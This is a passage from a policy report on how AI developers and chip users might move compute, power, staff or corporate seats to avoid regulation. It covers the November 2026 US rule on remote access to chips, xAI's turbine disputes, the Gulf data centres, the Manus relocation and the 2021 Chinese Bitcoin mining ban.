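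Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule and would replace it. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that industry and allied governments had protested against the rule, and that companies were then left unsure which parts still applied. Some of the rule's text had only repeated older BIS guidance. The 2023 requirement for Chinese-headquartered buyers predated the rule and never lapsed, so companies still had to comply with it.

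BIS began to address remote access through licence conditions. In January 2026 it set terms for licensing some chip sales to China (Federal Register, 2026). Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of the volume sold for use in the United States, and the buyer must screen its customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. Such conditions bind only companies that need a licence, so a Malaysian data centre that could import chips freely had no duty to screen its customers.

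Congress has considered a more direct approach, the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the 2018 export control statute to let BIS regulate remote access itself, whether or not a chip changes hands. The House of Representatives passed one version in September 2024 and another in January 2026, the second by 369 votes to 22. The second version went to the Senate and will lapse if it does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

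### The November 2026 rule

On 16 November 2026 BIS released an interim final rule under its existing powers, and it took effect three days later. Such a rule binds companies while the agency is still collecting comments, in this case until 19 January 2027. BIS says in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. ("Super Intelligence" is the term an executive order now prescribes for AI in American regulations.) Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

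The new section 744.24 requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips when a party has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre supplying a significant amount of computing to a Chinese company. The licence requirement still applies to the chips themselves, and the section does not declare that renting one out is an export. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the 2009 position without entirely overturning it.

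**Headquarters.** The rule restricts companies headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, a list of countries under American arms embargoes that includes China and, for this purpose, Hong Kong. It also restricts companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places, so a Beijing company cannot avoid the rule by renting through a Singapore subsidiary. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also covers indirect access, which should include leases through a reseller. A company that really moved its headquarters out of China could fall outside the test, although suppliers must also look into any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control.

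Computing becomes significant above 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. A provider adds up its capacity across "linked data centres", meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to assess whether the rule might count those sites together, and whether to separate the capacity that serves Chinese customers.

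Under the export regulations, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when someone deliberately avoids the facts. A supplier therefore can't protect itself by asking no questions. But if it makes proper inquiries and the customer deceives it, the supplier may have no knowledge and so need no licence. The rule's effectiveness depends on how well suppliers check their customers.

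The regulations treat a change in a chip's use within a country as a transfer. If a Malaysian operator imports 2,000 chips to serve local banks and leases them to a Chinese developer two years later, it then needs a licence even though the chips haven't moved. The rule also applies to an owner that had no part in the original purchase, and to a chip inside a foreign-made server, however small its share of the server's value.

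Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". BIS will review applications case by case, so the rule is not an outright ban.

The rule will be harder to monitor because it exempts "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social media companies use to choose what each user sees. A company such as ByteDance obviously needs these systems, which can run on the same kinds of chips that train language models. An inspector who found thousands of chips leased to an exempt service would still have to establish what the chips were running.

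A separate part of the rule now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. This applies regardless of who the data centre's customers are. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements, which Stan describes as monthly. An American cloud company can therefore keep equipping a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for one. The rule also restores licence requirements for several older groups of countries, which include the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

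The rule also rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. A Chinese developer that trains a model abroad, either below the threshold or under a licence, will not need a separate licence under that control to transfer the weights to China.

### The threshold in chips and megawatts

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold corresponds to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips.

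H100s usually come in servers of eight, and each server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts. The threshold is therefore about 95 servers, which draw just under one megawatt before cooling. The newer Blackwell B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 of them are enough, and a data centre crosses the threshold with its fifth 72-chip Nvidia rack. At Abilene's ratio of roughly two kilowatts per chip, 334 B200s need about 0.7 megawatts. Because the threshold is fixed in TPP, the power needed to reach it will probably keep falling as chips become more efficient.

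The reported leases were all well above it, assuming that the 300 Malaysian servers each held eight H100s and that all the Blackwell chips perform like B200s.

| Reported case | Chips | Approximate TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed company, Malaysia, March 2025 | 2,400 | 38 million | 3 |
| INF Tech, Indonesia, 2025 | 2,300 | 83 million | 7 |
| ByteDance plan, Malaysia, 2026 | 36,000 | 1.3 billion | 108 |

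The limit is strict compared with the Diffusion Rule's low-volume exception, which allowed each recipient 26,900,000 TPP a year, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. That is about 1,700 H100s, more than twice the new figure. But the exception limited how many chips a buyer could import in a year, whereas the new threshold limits how much capacity a data centre may supply to restricted customers.

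The threshold also doesn't limit how long a run may last. A developer renting 750 H100s stays just under it. In a year at full rated speed, those chips would perform about 4.7 × 10^25 operations, nearly five times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about half of California's. Real runs achieve perhaps a third to a half of that. The rule therefore leaves room for some serious training, but the developer would wait much longer for a model that competitors could train in weeks on a large cluster.

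A lease at the threshold uses about a megawatt. A large AI site uses a hundred times as much, so the lease might occupy 1% of a building that is otherwise full of lawful customers, and no satellite image or electricity bill could reveal it. Satellites may still help to find the data centre, but whether section 744.24 applies depends on who is renting the chips, and that information is in the operator's contracts, payment records and account logs. Each operator sees only its own customers, so if a company rents from several unconnected providers, a regulator would have to combine their records to learn how much computing power it rents in total.

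### The case for the rule and the case against

The argument for the rule is that controls on shipping chips achieve much less if a Chinese developer can rent the chips in another country. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, makes this case in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), calling rental a loophole that China had exploited for years. BIS describes the rule more modestly as a "logical extension" of its controls on shipments.

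The rule also gives BIS some power over data centres that its officers cannot enter. Operators need new chips every few years, and almost all of the best chips fall under American controls. The threat of losing future supplies should therefore matter even to an operator that has never appeared in an American court, though less to one that plans to run its existing chips until they wear out.

The rule is expensive for host states, though. According to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data centre investment since 2021, and analysts expect closer scrutiny to slow the sector's growth. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, says the rule could end the region's data centre boom. These countries could lose more than Chinese leases, because the licence requirement also applies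 to local operators with no Chinese customers.

Another objection is that rental gave the United States some leverage. An operator can cut off a customer who rents American chips, but the US government can't shut down a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia. Pushing Chinese developers towards domestic hardware gives up that option and brings Huawei more business. The objection would be stronger if Chinese developers could easily replace the computing power they rent, but about 10% of the world's AI compute is in China, so many of them probably can't for some time. The option was also of little use to a government that never intended to cut off the rentals.

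Enforcement may be the rule's weakest point. In 2023, researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reported that BIS had a single export control officer covering all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Even if the agency has added several since then, that is few for a region where Malaysia alone has 117 approved data centre projects. BIS must rely on suppliers to do most of the checking, and its relations with them are not close. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) observes that the Commerce Department is stressing enforcement while engaging less with industry, and proposes ways to keep the compliance burden manageable. Large cloud companies can bear that burden more easily than small ones.

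The legal status of earlier leases is also disputed. Morrison Foerster says that the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about past deployments in which Chinese companies had remote access, but Wiley states plainly that export controls did not previously bar data centres from providing such access. BIS might argue from the 2023 requirement, which the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes as covering chips "destined for" Chinese-headquartered entities. If an operator bought a cluster to order for one Chinese tenant, the chips were arguably destined for that tenant even though the operator kept title to them. The argument is much weaker for a general cloud service that happened to have Chinese customers, and the 2009 opinion counts against it in both cases.

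This dispute could undermine the 90-day period. An operator that applies for a licence tells BIS which Chinese companies it has been serving and on what scale. If it fears BIS will treat the earlier service as a violation, it has a reason to end the lease quietly instead. BIS would lose one of its best chances to learn how much offshore rental there was. A clear promise not to pursue past leases that relied on the 2009 opinion would probably produce more applications.

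### Malaysia, Singapore and the next host

Both governments have said they will cooperate. In its first statement, on 16 November, Singapore called itself "a trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to get round other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). The next day the digital minister, Josephine Teo, asked for "trusted access" for legitimate businesses, as Ng (2026) puts it in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong then made the most concrete offer, saying that Singapore could help the United States check how companies in Singapore use AI chips, and would act firmly against those that used the country to get round export controls (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip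 use*).

If Singapore carries out that offer, American officials would have the host country's consent they need for inspections. But Wong has not committed Singapore to a specific number of inspections or to sharing customer records, which are mostly what a check under section 744.24 would need.

Malaysia has been more cautious. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that operators buying American chips must comply with American rules, but asked Washington to clarify the licensing process and how the rule applies to data centres that serve third parties. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions* (2026) reports that the government will notify all 117 approved projects once it officially receives the requirements. The government is also looking into alleged re-exports of chips and considering a data centre law, which could give it better information about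 who uses these sites.

Neither government can easily refuse. BIS has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and the possible consequences it lists include import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower standing in the American export control system. A state whose data centre industry depends on Nvidia would risk that industry by protecting its Chinese tenants. The same threat should discourage other countries from offering themselves as replacements, and the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list of five.

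It is too early for investment figures to show whether demand is moving elsewhere. At the start of December, the rule had been in force for about two weeks and existing services had until February to obtain licences. A new data centre takes about two years to build. The rule's design suggests that a Malaysian or Singaporean operator with no Chinese customers could gain by building in a country that does not require a destination licence. A Chinese developer would gain nothing from following it there, because section 744.24 applies to data centres everywhere. To keep using American chips on a large scale, the developer would need a licence, a supplier that failed to identify it, or a headquarters outside China.

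## Moving the power supply, the staff or the company

A developer also needs electricity, staff and a registered company, and it can place each somewhere else. Registering a company in another country can take weeks, while persuading hundreds of researchers to move there may be impossible. Electricity used to be the hardest of the three to move, because a large site had to wait for a connection to the local grid, but some developers now use their own power plants.

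### Why electricity decides where large sites go

The largest planned data centres need a gigawatt or more of power, about the output of a nuclear reactor. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* cites a forecast that data centres will use 9–17% of American electricity by 2030, up from 4–5% today. Before connecting a site this large, a utility has to study whether its lines can carry the load, and it may have to build substations or power stations. That can take years, and chips lose value while they sit unused. Developers therefore go where they can get power soonest, even if it costs more.

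Generating power on site avoids most of the wait for a grid connection. A developer installs gas turbines near the data centre and buys fuel from a pipeline company. The grid operator also learns less about the site. A utility learns a customer's expected peak demand before connecting the site and meters its consumption afterwards, and these figures give a good idea of how much computing the site can do. Power generated on site may never pass through the utility's meters. The main federal survey of American power plants also leaves out plants with no grid connection.

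Generating power on site doesn't hide a data centre from everyone. At typical efficiency, 500 megawatts of turbines burn roughly 100 million cubic feet of gas a day, so the gas supplier knows it has a very large new customer. Air quality regulators may require a permit that lists every turbine, and neighbours can hear the machines. On-site generation would count as infrastructural arbitrage if a developer chose it to avoid the grid operator's notice, but in the best-documented case, speed is enough to explain the choice.

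### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

In June 2024 the Memphis chamber of commerce announced that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (now part of SpaceX), would build a supercomputer in the city. xAI began installing gas turbines at the site, later called Colossus 1, soon afterwards. That August the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), whose lawyers represent opponents of the project, asked the Shelby County Health Department for the turbines' permits. The department had none, according to SELC's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*. County officials said temporary turbines did not need permits. The Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* reported that the site might soon draw power from the grid instead.

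xAI applied in January 2025 for a permit to run 15 turbines. In April, SELC released aerial photographs of 35. The mayor, Paul Young, said that only 15 of them were running, but thermal images that SELC obtained later that month showed more than 30 in operation. In June the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, gave notice that it would sue. xAI then removed the turbines that had no permit, and on 2 July the county approved the other 15. SELC appealed, but the local air pollution board dismissed the appeal as moot in December.

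Colossus 2, the company's second data centre, is also in Memphis, but its power plant is just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. An xAI subsidiary, MZX Tech, bought the site of a former power station there on 16 July 2025, the day SELC appealed against the Memphis permit. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) uses emails to reconstruct what happened next. On 25 July xAI told Mississippi's environmental regulator about its plans, and four days later the regulator replied that the turbines would be exempt. It considered them mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months. The first three were on site by 1 August.

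By early January 2026 there were at least 27 turbines, with a combined capacity of 495 megawatts. At Abilene's ratio of about two kilowatts per chip, that would power almost 250,000 chips. The regulator knew how many turbines there were because xAI's consultants emailed it regular updates, but the public knew much less. SELC dates the first public sign of the turbines to November 2025, when neighbours complained about the noise.

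In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stated in a new rule that a turbine on a trailer can still count as "stationary", which weakened xAI's case for an exemption. The company applied that month for 41 permanent turbines. Mississippi's permit board unanimously approved them in March to replace the 27 temporary ones, the Mississippi Free Press reported. The temporary turbines kept running, and by May there were 46 of them, according to Gizmodo.

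The NAACP sued in April under the Clean Air Act, a federal law that private citizens can enforce in court. It alleges that the 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times the level at which a new plant needs a permit and the best available pollution controls. It asks the court to shut the plant until xAI has the required permits and to impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. xAI says that the turbines are exempt and that it relied on the state regulator's view.

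In June the US Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed. It submitted a Pentagon declaration that the military relies on xAI's model. Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* observes that the EPA's own wording on trailers appears to contradict the government's position. On 19 October the court let the government join but refused to dismiss the case, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). (Earthjustice, an environmental law group, represents the NAACP together with SELC.)

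The court rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss on 30 October. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that Judge Debra Brown accepted that the regulator had told xAI of its position, but held that this did not bind the court. The judge wrote that the plant is not a mobile source under the federal rules that Mississippi has adopted. The ruling lets the case continue but does not settle what xAI must pay or whether the turbines must stop. Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* listed no later ruling as of 22 November.

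### How far the turbine case was arbitrage

The dispute in Memphis and Southaven is about air pollution, and nobody has suggested that xAI put its turbines in Mississippi to avoid rules on AI. The case is useful because xAI split one data centre between two states, so officials in Mississippi decided on the power plant for computers in Tennessee.

| | Memphis, Tennessee | Southaven, Mississippi |
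|---|---|---|
| Data centre supplied | Colossus 1 | Colossus 2 |
| Official view of temporary turbines | No permit needed | No permit needed |
| Permanent turbines approved | 15 | 41 |
| Time from application to approval | Five to six months | Eight weeks |

Mississippi was quicker and allowed more, as a developer seeking lighter regulation would want. It was also politically friendlier. Governor Tate Reeves backed the project, in which xAI had invested more than $20 billion according to Reuters (2026). He argued that closing the turbines would cause "immediate and substantial disruption to the state’s economy", DeSoto County News reported.

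But the two states treated temporary turbines in almost the same way, so xAI gained little on that point by crossing the state line. The Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities* quotes an xAI manager as saying that the company planned to repeat at Colossus 2 what it had done at Colossus 1. A former power station close to the data centre is also an obvious place for turbines, whatever the local rules. Crossing the state line probably had some effect on speed and scale. Classifying a 495-megawatt plant as a set of mobile machines mattered more, and that is much closer to Riles's categorical arbitrage.

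Federal law applied on both sides of the border, so the move could not avoid it. Local, state and federal officials all declined to enforce it against the temporary turbines, and private plaintiffs brought the challenge instead. California's SB 53 has no equivalent provision for private suits. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties under it, so neighbours or advocacy groups could not bring the case themselves if a developer breached the law and the attorney general did nothing.

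The potential penalty is also small compared with the value of starting early. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that each day's delay to a 100-megawatt data centre costs $1.5 million, which scales up to about $7.4 million for 495 megawatts. The maximum penalty for one violation is $124,426 a day, less than 2% of that. Even if the court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum would be $3.4 million a day. The scaling is crude, but the comparison suggests that only an order to switch off the turbines would have changed xAI's decision.

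### The Gulf campuses

Developers went to the Gulf for power, money and fast approval. In May 2025 the UAE and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which will draw on nuclear, solar and gas power. G42, an Emirati AI company, is building it. The first large project on the campus is Stargate UAE, a planned 1-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI and its partners. Gulf state funds have also invested heavily in American AI developers, which gives them another reason to build in the Gulf.

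A campus of this size depends on the host government. At full load, a 5-gigawatt campus would use roughly a quarter as much electricity as the whole UAE generated in 2023, so the government has to plan for the load and will know when it arrives. Outsiders have less information. The Federation of American Scientists compared satellite images with company announcements for another Emirati site, the Ajman data centre, and concluded that official construction timelines are not reliable enough to use alone.

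These campuses are not an escape from American AI law. Companies announced them before SB 53 passed, when there was little such law. Putting a cluster in Abu Dhabi removes only the jurisdiction based on where the hardware is, since OpenAI remains a Californian company. It also makes the developer more dependent on the US government, because sending advanced chips to the UAE requires an export licence and sending them to a data centre in Texas does not.

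The United States has used those licences to impose conditions. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, both companies accepted a binding security agreement negotiated with the American and Emirati governments, and G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. That September, BIS created a programme that let approved foreign data centres receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, the operators had to disclose their customers and security arrangements, report regularly and accept on-site reviews by American officials.

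The 2025 agreement with the UAE also relied on American companies, which the Commerce Department said would run the data centres. The UAE promised to align its rules with American ones to prevent diversion. In November 2025 the department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, subject to "rigorous security and reporting requirements". At two kilowatts per chip, 35,000 chips need about 70 megawatts, or 1.4% of the campus's planned 5 gigawatts. Filling the rest of the campus will take many more chips, so the US can review the operator's conduct before it approves them.

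The department has not published the licences in full, so it is hard to judge how strict the monitoring is. The monitoring's stated purpose is to stop chips or computing power from reaching China. That requires officials to know where the chips are and who rents them, but not what a lawful tenant has trained or how dangerous it is. Still, if the licence conditions include on-site reviews, American officials could have a clearer right to inspect a data centre in Abu Dhabi than one in Texas, since SB 53 gives California no power to inspect either. A government that wanted to oversee training abroad could use the same licences to require reports on large training runs.

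### Manus and the nationality of a company

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports with little supervision. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, was a Chinese start-up with offices in Beijing and Wuhan. Manus relied on other companies' language models, so the start-up had no large training cluster to move.

The company launched Manus in March 2025 and soon raised $75 million in a round led by the American venture capital firm Benchmark. It then closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff there and moved to Singapore. Reincorporating in Singapore allowed its parent to get around US limits on investment in Chinese AI companies, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). Those limits depend partly on where a company has its seat, so a company can escape them by moving its seat.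 If avoiding them was the aim, this was jurisdictional arbitrage in the full sense. The move caused a few months of disruption, and the company lost much of its Chinese workforce.

Meta bought Manus in late December 2025 for more than $2 billion. China opened an investigation soon after the announcement, and its planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, later ordered the companies to reverse the sale on national security grounds. Meta maintained that the deal had "complied fully with applicable law", as *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) reports. By June, Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus, according to Lee (2026), *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*.

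On 11 August, Manus told users that it was becoming independent again. *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reports that it would delete some users' data dating from the acquisition on 29 December onwards. The founders were back in control by September, but the ownership was still unsettled. China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) mentions talks that could make Tencent, a Chinese technology group, the largest shareholder.

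China thus treated a company registered in Singapore, with an American owner, as still subject to its review. Changing the registration did not change the founders' citizenship or move their families, and they had developed the technology in China. Meta also has business interests in China that it would not want to lose. But the order did not force Manus to return to China, and the company stayed in Singapore.

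China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) calls the outcome "a rare unwinding" of a cross-border technology deal, so the case may not be typical. It is still relevant to the November 2026 rule on remote access. If a Chinese developer moved its headquarters to Singapore to avoid that rule, China might block the sale or investment that made the move worthwhile.

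### A rule that follows people

One set of US controls applies to individuals. In October 2022 BIS restricted what "US persons" may do to help China make advanced chips. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under American law, and anyone physically in the United States. A US person needs a licence to ship, service or help supply items for a Chinese plant if they know it makes chips above certain technical levels. For processors, this meant roughly the 14- or 16-nanometre generation and anything more advanced.

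The rule applies even if the item contains no American technology. An American engineer working for a Dutch company could therefore need a licence to repair a Dutch machine in Shanghai, while a Dutch colleague could do the same job without one. Within days, the Dutch toolmaker ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China, and American toolmakers withdrew staff from Chinese plants. In 2023 BIS exempted individuals who work for companies based in the US or certain allied countries, because other controls already covered most of that work.

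This jurisdiction is hard to escape by moving, since an American citizen in Beijing is still a US person. But an employer can replace the American with someone else, or the American can give up citizenship, as the chairman of the Chinese toolmaker AMEC reportedly did. Both steps are lawful but burdensome enough that most people will not take them.

The October 2022 rule covers chipmaking but not model training. BIS's May 2025 policy statement went a little further, warning US persons against supporting the training of models for Chinese military or weapons uses. Congress or BIS could also restrict American engineers from helping with large unlicensed training runs anywhere in the world, but this would bind only part of the workforce. The think tank MacroPolo, which tracked authors at a leading AI conference in 2022, found that 38% of top researchers at American institutions had taken their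 first degree in China and 37% in the US. Many of those who studied in China have since become US permanent residents or citizens. Those who have not would stop being US persons when they left the country.

### Threats to leave

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in London that the company would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't. Two days later he said OpenAI had no plans to leave. The company announced a Dublin office that September, later opened others in the EU, and in July 2025 said it would sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

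The threat to stop selling in Europe came just after OpenAI had returned to the Italian market. The company had blocked ChatGPT in Italy after the data protection authority there ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and restored the service about a month later with new privacy measures. This suggests that a large market is worth some compliance costs.

In 2024 the same argument arose in California over SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and undergo audits. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that August that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, answered that leaving would achieve nothing, because the bill applied to any company doing business in California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

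A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter bill, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta kept their headquarters in California. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the state's attorney general announced that the company had committed to stay in California. OpenAI had warned of a move in both disputes but did not carry it out in either.

Such threats may not always be empty. OpenAI had lobbied for changes to the EU Act, and the final text did not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default, which was one of its requests. SB 1047 never became law. In both cases the developer stayed under milder rules than those it had objected to, so nobody knows what it would have done under the original ones. The warnings may also have helped to produce the milder rules, and a credible threat to leave can matter to a regulator as much as a departure.

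Musk announced in 2024 that SpaceX and the social media company X would move their headquarters from California to Texas, citing a Californian law about schools and transgender pupils. He had supported SB 1047, so AI regulation does not explain the decision. A company's place of registration can reveal little about where it works. According to the NAACP's complaint, xAI was incorporated in Nevada but had its main place of business in California, while MZX Tech was a Wyoming company run from Texas. The data centres were in Tennessee.

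### How tied staff are to a few cities

Most leading American developers have their main offices in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. A researcher who leaves one Bay Area laboratory can join another without moving house, and California makes this easier by refusing to enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. A laboratory that moved to a country with no other AI employers would be asking its staff to give up the option of changing jobs locally, and would risk losing them to competitors who stayed.

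The economist Enrico Moretti measured the advantage of such clusters in a 2021 study of American inventors. Ten cities held about 70% of those working in computer science. Moretti estimated that an inventor's output of patents rises by about 0.07% when the local cluster grows by 1%. On that estimate, moving to a cluster one-tenth the size would reduce output by

1 − 0.1^0.07 ≈ 15%.

Patents are an imperfect measure of AI research, and the data predate today's laboratories. But a 15% loss of research output would harm a company in a close race, probably far more than writing the reports that SB 53 requires.

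Laboratories also tend to open offices where researchers already live. In December 2024 OpenAI hired three researchers from Google DeepMind in Zurich and set up an office there for them. Meta hired the same three a few months later. If even companies with large salary budgets go to the researchers, a developer would probably struggle to move hundreds of them to a country chosen for its laws.

This evidence applies best to moving a whole laboratory. A small team can move, as Manus did, and a large company can transfer one sensitive project to an existing foreign office. Fewer people may also need to move in future. Inference Magazine argues that AI could take over much of the intellectual work in science and guide less experienced people through the physical tasks, and that companies will increasingly choose locations based on computing power, electricity costs and regulation. Specialised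 equipment and practical know-how would still keep laboratory science in place for a time, but AI research needs little equipment apart from computers, which staff can already use from another country.

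## What happened when China banned Bitcoin mining

In the spring of 2021 China had close to half of the world's Bitcoin mining, and its government ordered the whole industry to stop. No country has done this to AI developers, so the ban is probably the best evidence of how fast an industry built on specialised chips can leave a country, and how well outsiders can track it.

Bitcoin is a digital currency with no central bank. Computers called miners compete to add the next batch of payments to a shared record by guessing repeatedly at the answer to a numerical puzzle, and the winner receives new coins. The network's hashrate is the total speed of all the miners, measured in exahashes per second (EH/s), or billions of billions of guesses a second. Since about 2013, miners have used chips that can do nothing else. Electricity made up more than 80% of the cash operating costs of the 49 mining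 firms surveyed for the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025). Like AI compute, mining needs specialised chips and a lot of power, and its owners can put the machines on a truck and restart them in another country.

### The crackdown and the recovery

China's share of world hashrate was already falling before the ban. The Cambridge centre put it at 75.5% in September 2019 (Rauchs, 2021, *Geographic shift*) and at 46% in April 2021, according to the news site ForkLog. Beijing announced the crackdown in May, citing financial stability and energy use. *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (Estecahandy, 2023) dates the formal ban to September, but most miners didn't wait for it. World hashrate fell by 38% in June and reached its lowest point, 57 EH/s, on 27 June. The centre recorded no mining in China in July and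 August.

The world's total Bitcoin hashrate recovered within six months. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) gives 194 EH/s for 21 December 2021, almost the level before the ban, and a new record of 248 EH/s in February 2022.

Bitcoin's design encourages this kind of recovery. The network issues coins at a roughly fixed rate however many machines are running, so a miner with hashrate *h* in a network of total hashrate *H* can expect a fraction *h*/*H* of them. When *H* fell by 38%, and the network had adjusted the difficulty of its puzzle, each machine still running earned

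1 ÷ (1 − 0.38) ≈ 1.6

times as many coins as before. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) argues from this mechanism that a national ban moves hashrate instead of removing it, unless the ban permanently lowers the price of bitcoin. A shortage of new machines can delay the recovery. Some of the growth in late 2021 must have come from new machines, and the totals don't separate these from the ones that left China.

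The table shows where the hashrate went. The 2021 and 2022 figures come from the Cambridge centre, which has not updated its map since. The 2026 figures come from *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026), published by a mining services company that uses its own method, so small differences between the last two columns mean little.

| Share of world hashrate | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 | June 2026 |
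|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21% | 12% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% | 37% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% | 2% |
| Russia | 7% | 11% | 5% | 17% |

The American share doubled in four months, but much of the increase came from China's exit shrinking the global total. If China's 46% had vanished and nobody else had added a machine, the US share would have risen from 16.8% to about 31% (16.8 ÷ 0.54), and Kazakhstan's from 8.2% to about 15%. Both countries gained more than that, but the additional gains were smaller, at least by August. American growth became much clearer afterwards, when US capacity rose from 43 EH/s in August to 71 EH/s in January.

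### Why the map went to zero

Bitcoin's public record doesn't show where miners are. But most miners join a pool, a service that combines their guesses and shares out the winnings, and the pool can see the internet address each one connects from. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology*, a few large pools used these addresses to add up their members' hashrate by country, then sent the centre the totals without the addresses. The centre combined the totals and assumed that the rest of the world's hashrate was distributed the same way. Its sample covered between 32% and 38% of world hashrate, mostly from pools with Chinese origins.

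A miner can defeat this method by connecting through a server in another country, and the centre knew that some did. In August 2021 its map showed Ireland and Germany with more than 4% of world hashrate each, although the centre knew of no significant mining in either. It considered the problem modest in normal times, because a detour slows the connection and a miner who reports a winning guess late may earn nothing for it.

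The ban gave miners enough reason to hide their locations. In September 2021, China's recorded share of Bitcoin mining jumped from zero to 22%, or 30 EH/s. Nobody could have found or built that many hidden sites in a month, and the centre concluded that many Chinese miners had probably never stopped, but had used foreign servers during the worst of the crackdown and returned to Chinese ones when they felt safer.

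The world total of mining power gives a partial check, since it is calculated from the rate at which miners solve puzzles and doesn't depend on anyone's address. *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* (2025) considers large-scale hiding unlikely because the fall in the total roughly matched China's earlier share. But the match is only approximate. If the total before the ban was 100, with 46 in China and 54 elsewhere, a 38% fall leaves 62, which is 8 more than the rest of the world had. Those 8 could be Chinese machines that kept running or new machines abroad. So probably most Chinese miners switched off in June, and many of them switched back on over the summer while appearing to be elsewhere. If so, part of the 20% rebound in July and August, which Rauchs took as a sign of machines redeployed overseas, happened in China.

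This is a problem for anyone who wants to monitor AI in a similar way. The pool data worked reasonably well while miners had little reason to hide, but failed in the months when a regulator would most have wanted them. A reading of zero right after a ban should therefore be taken as only very weak evidence that the activity has stopped.

### Mining under the ban

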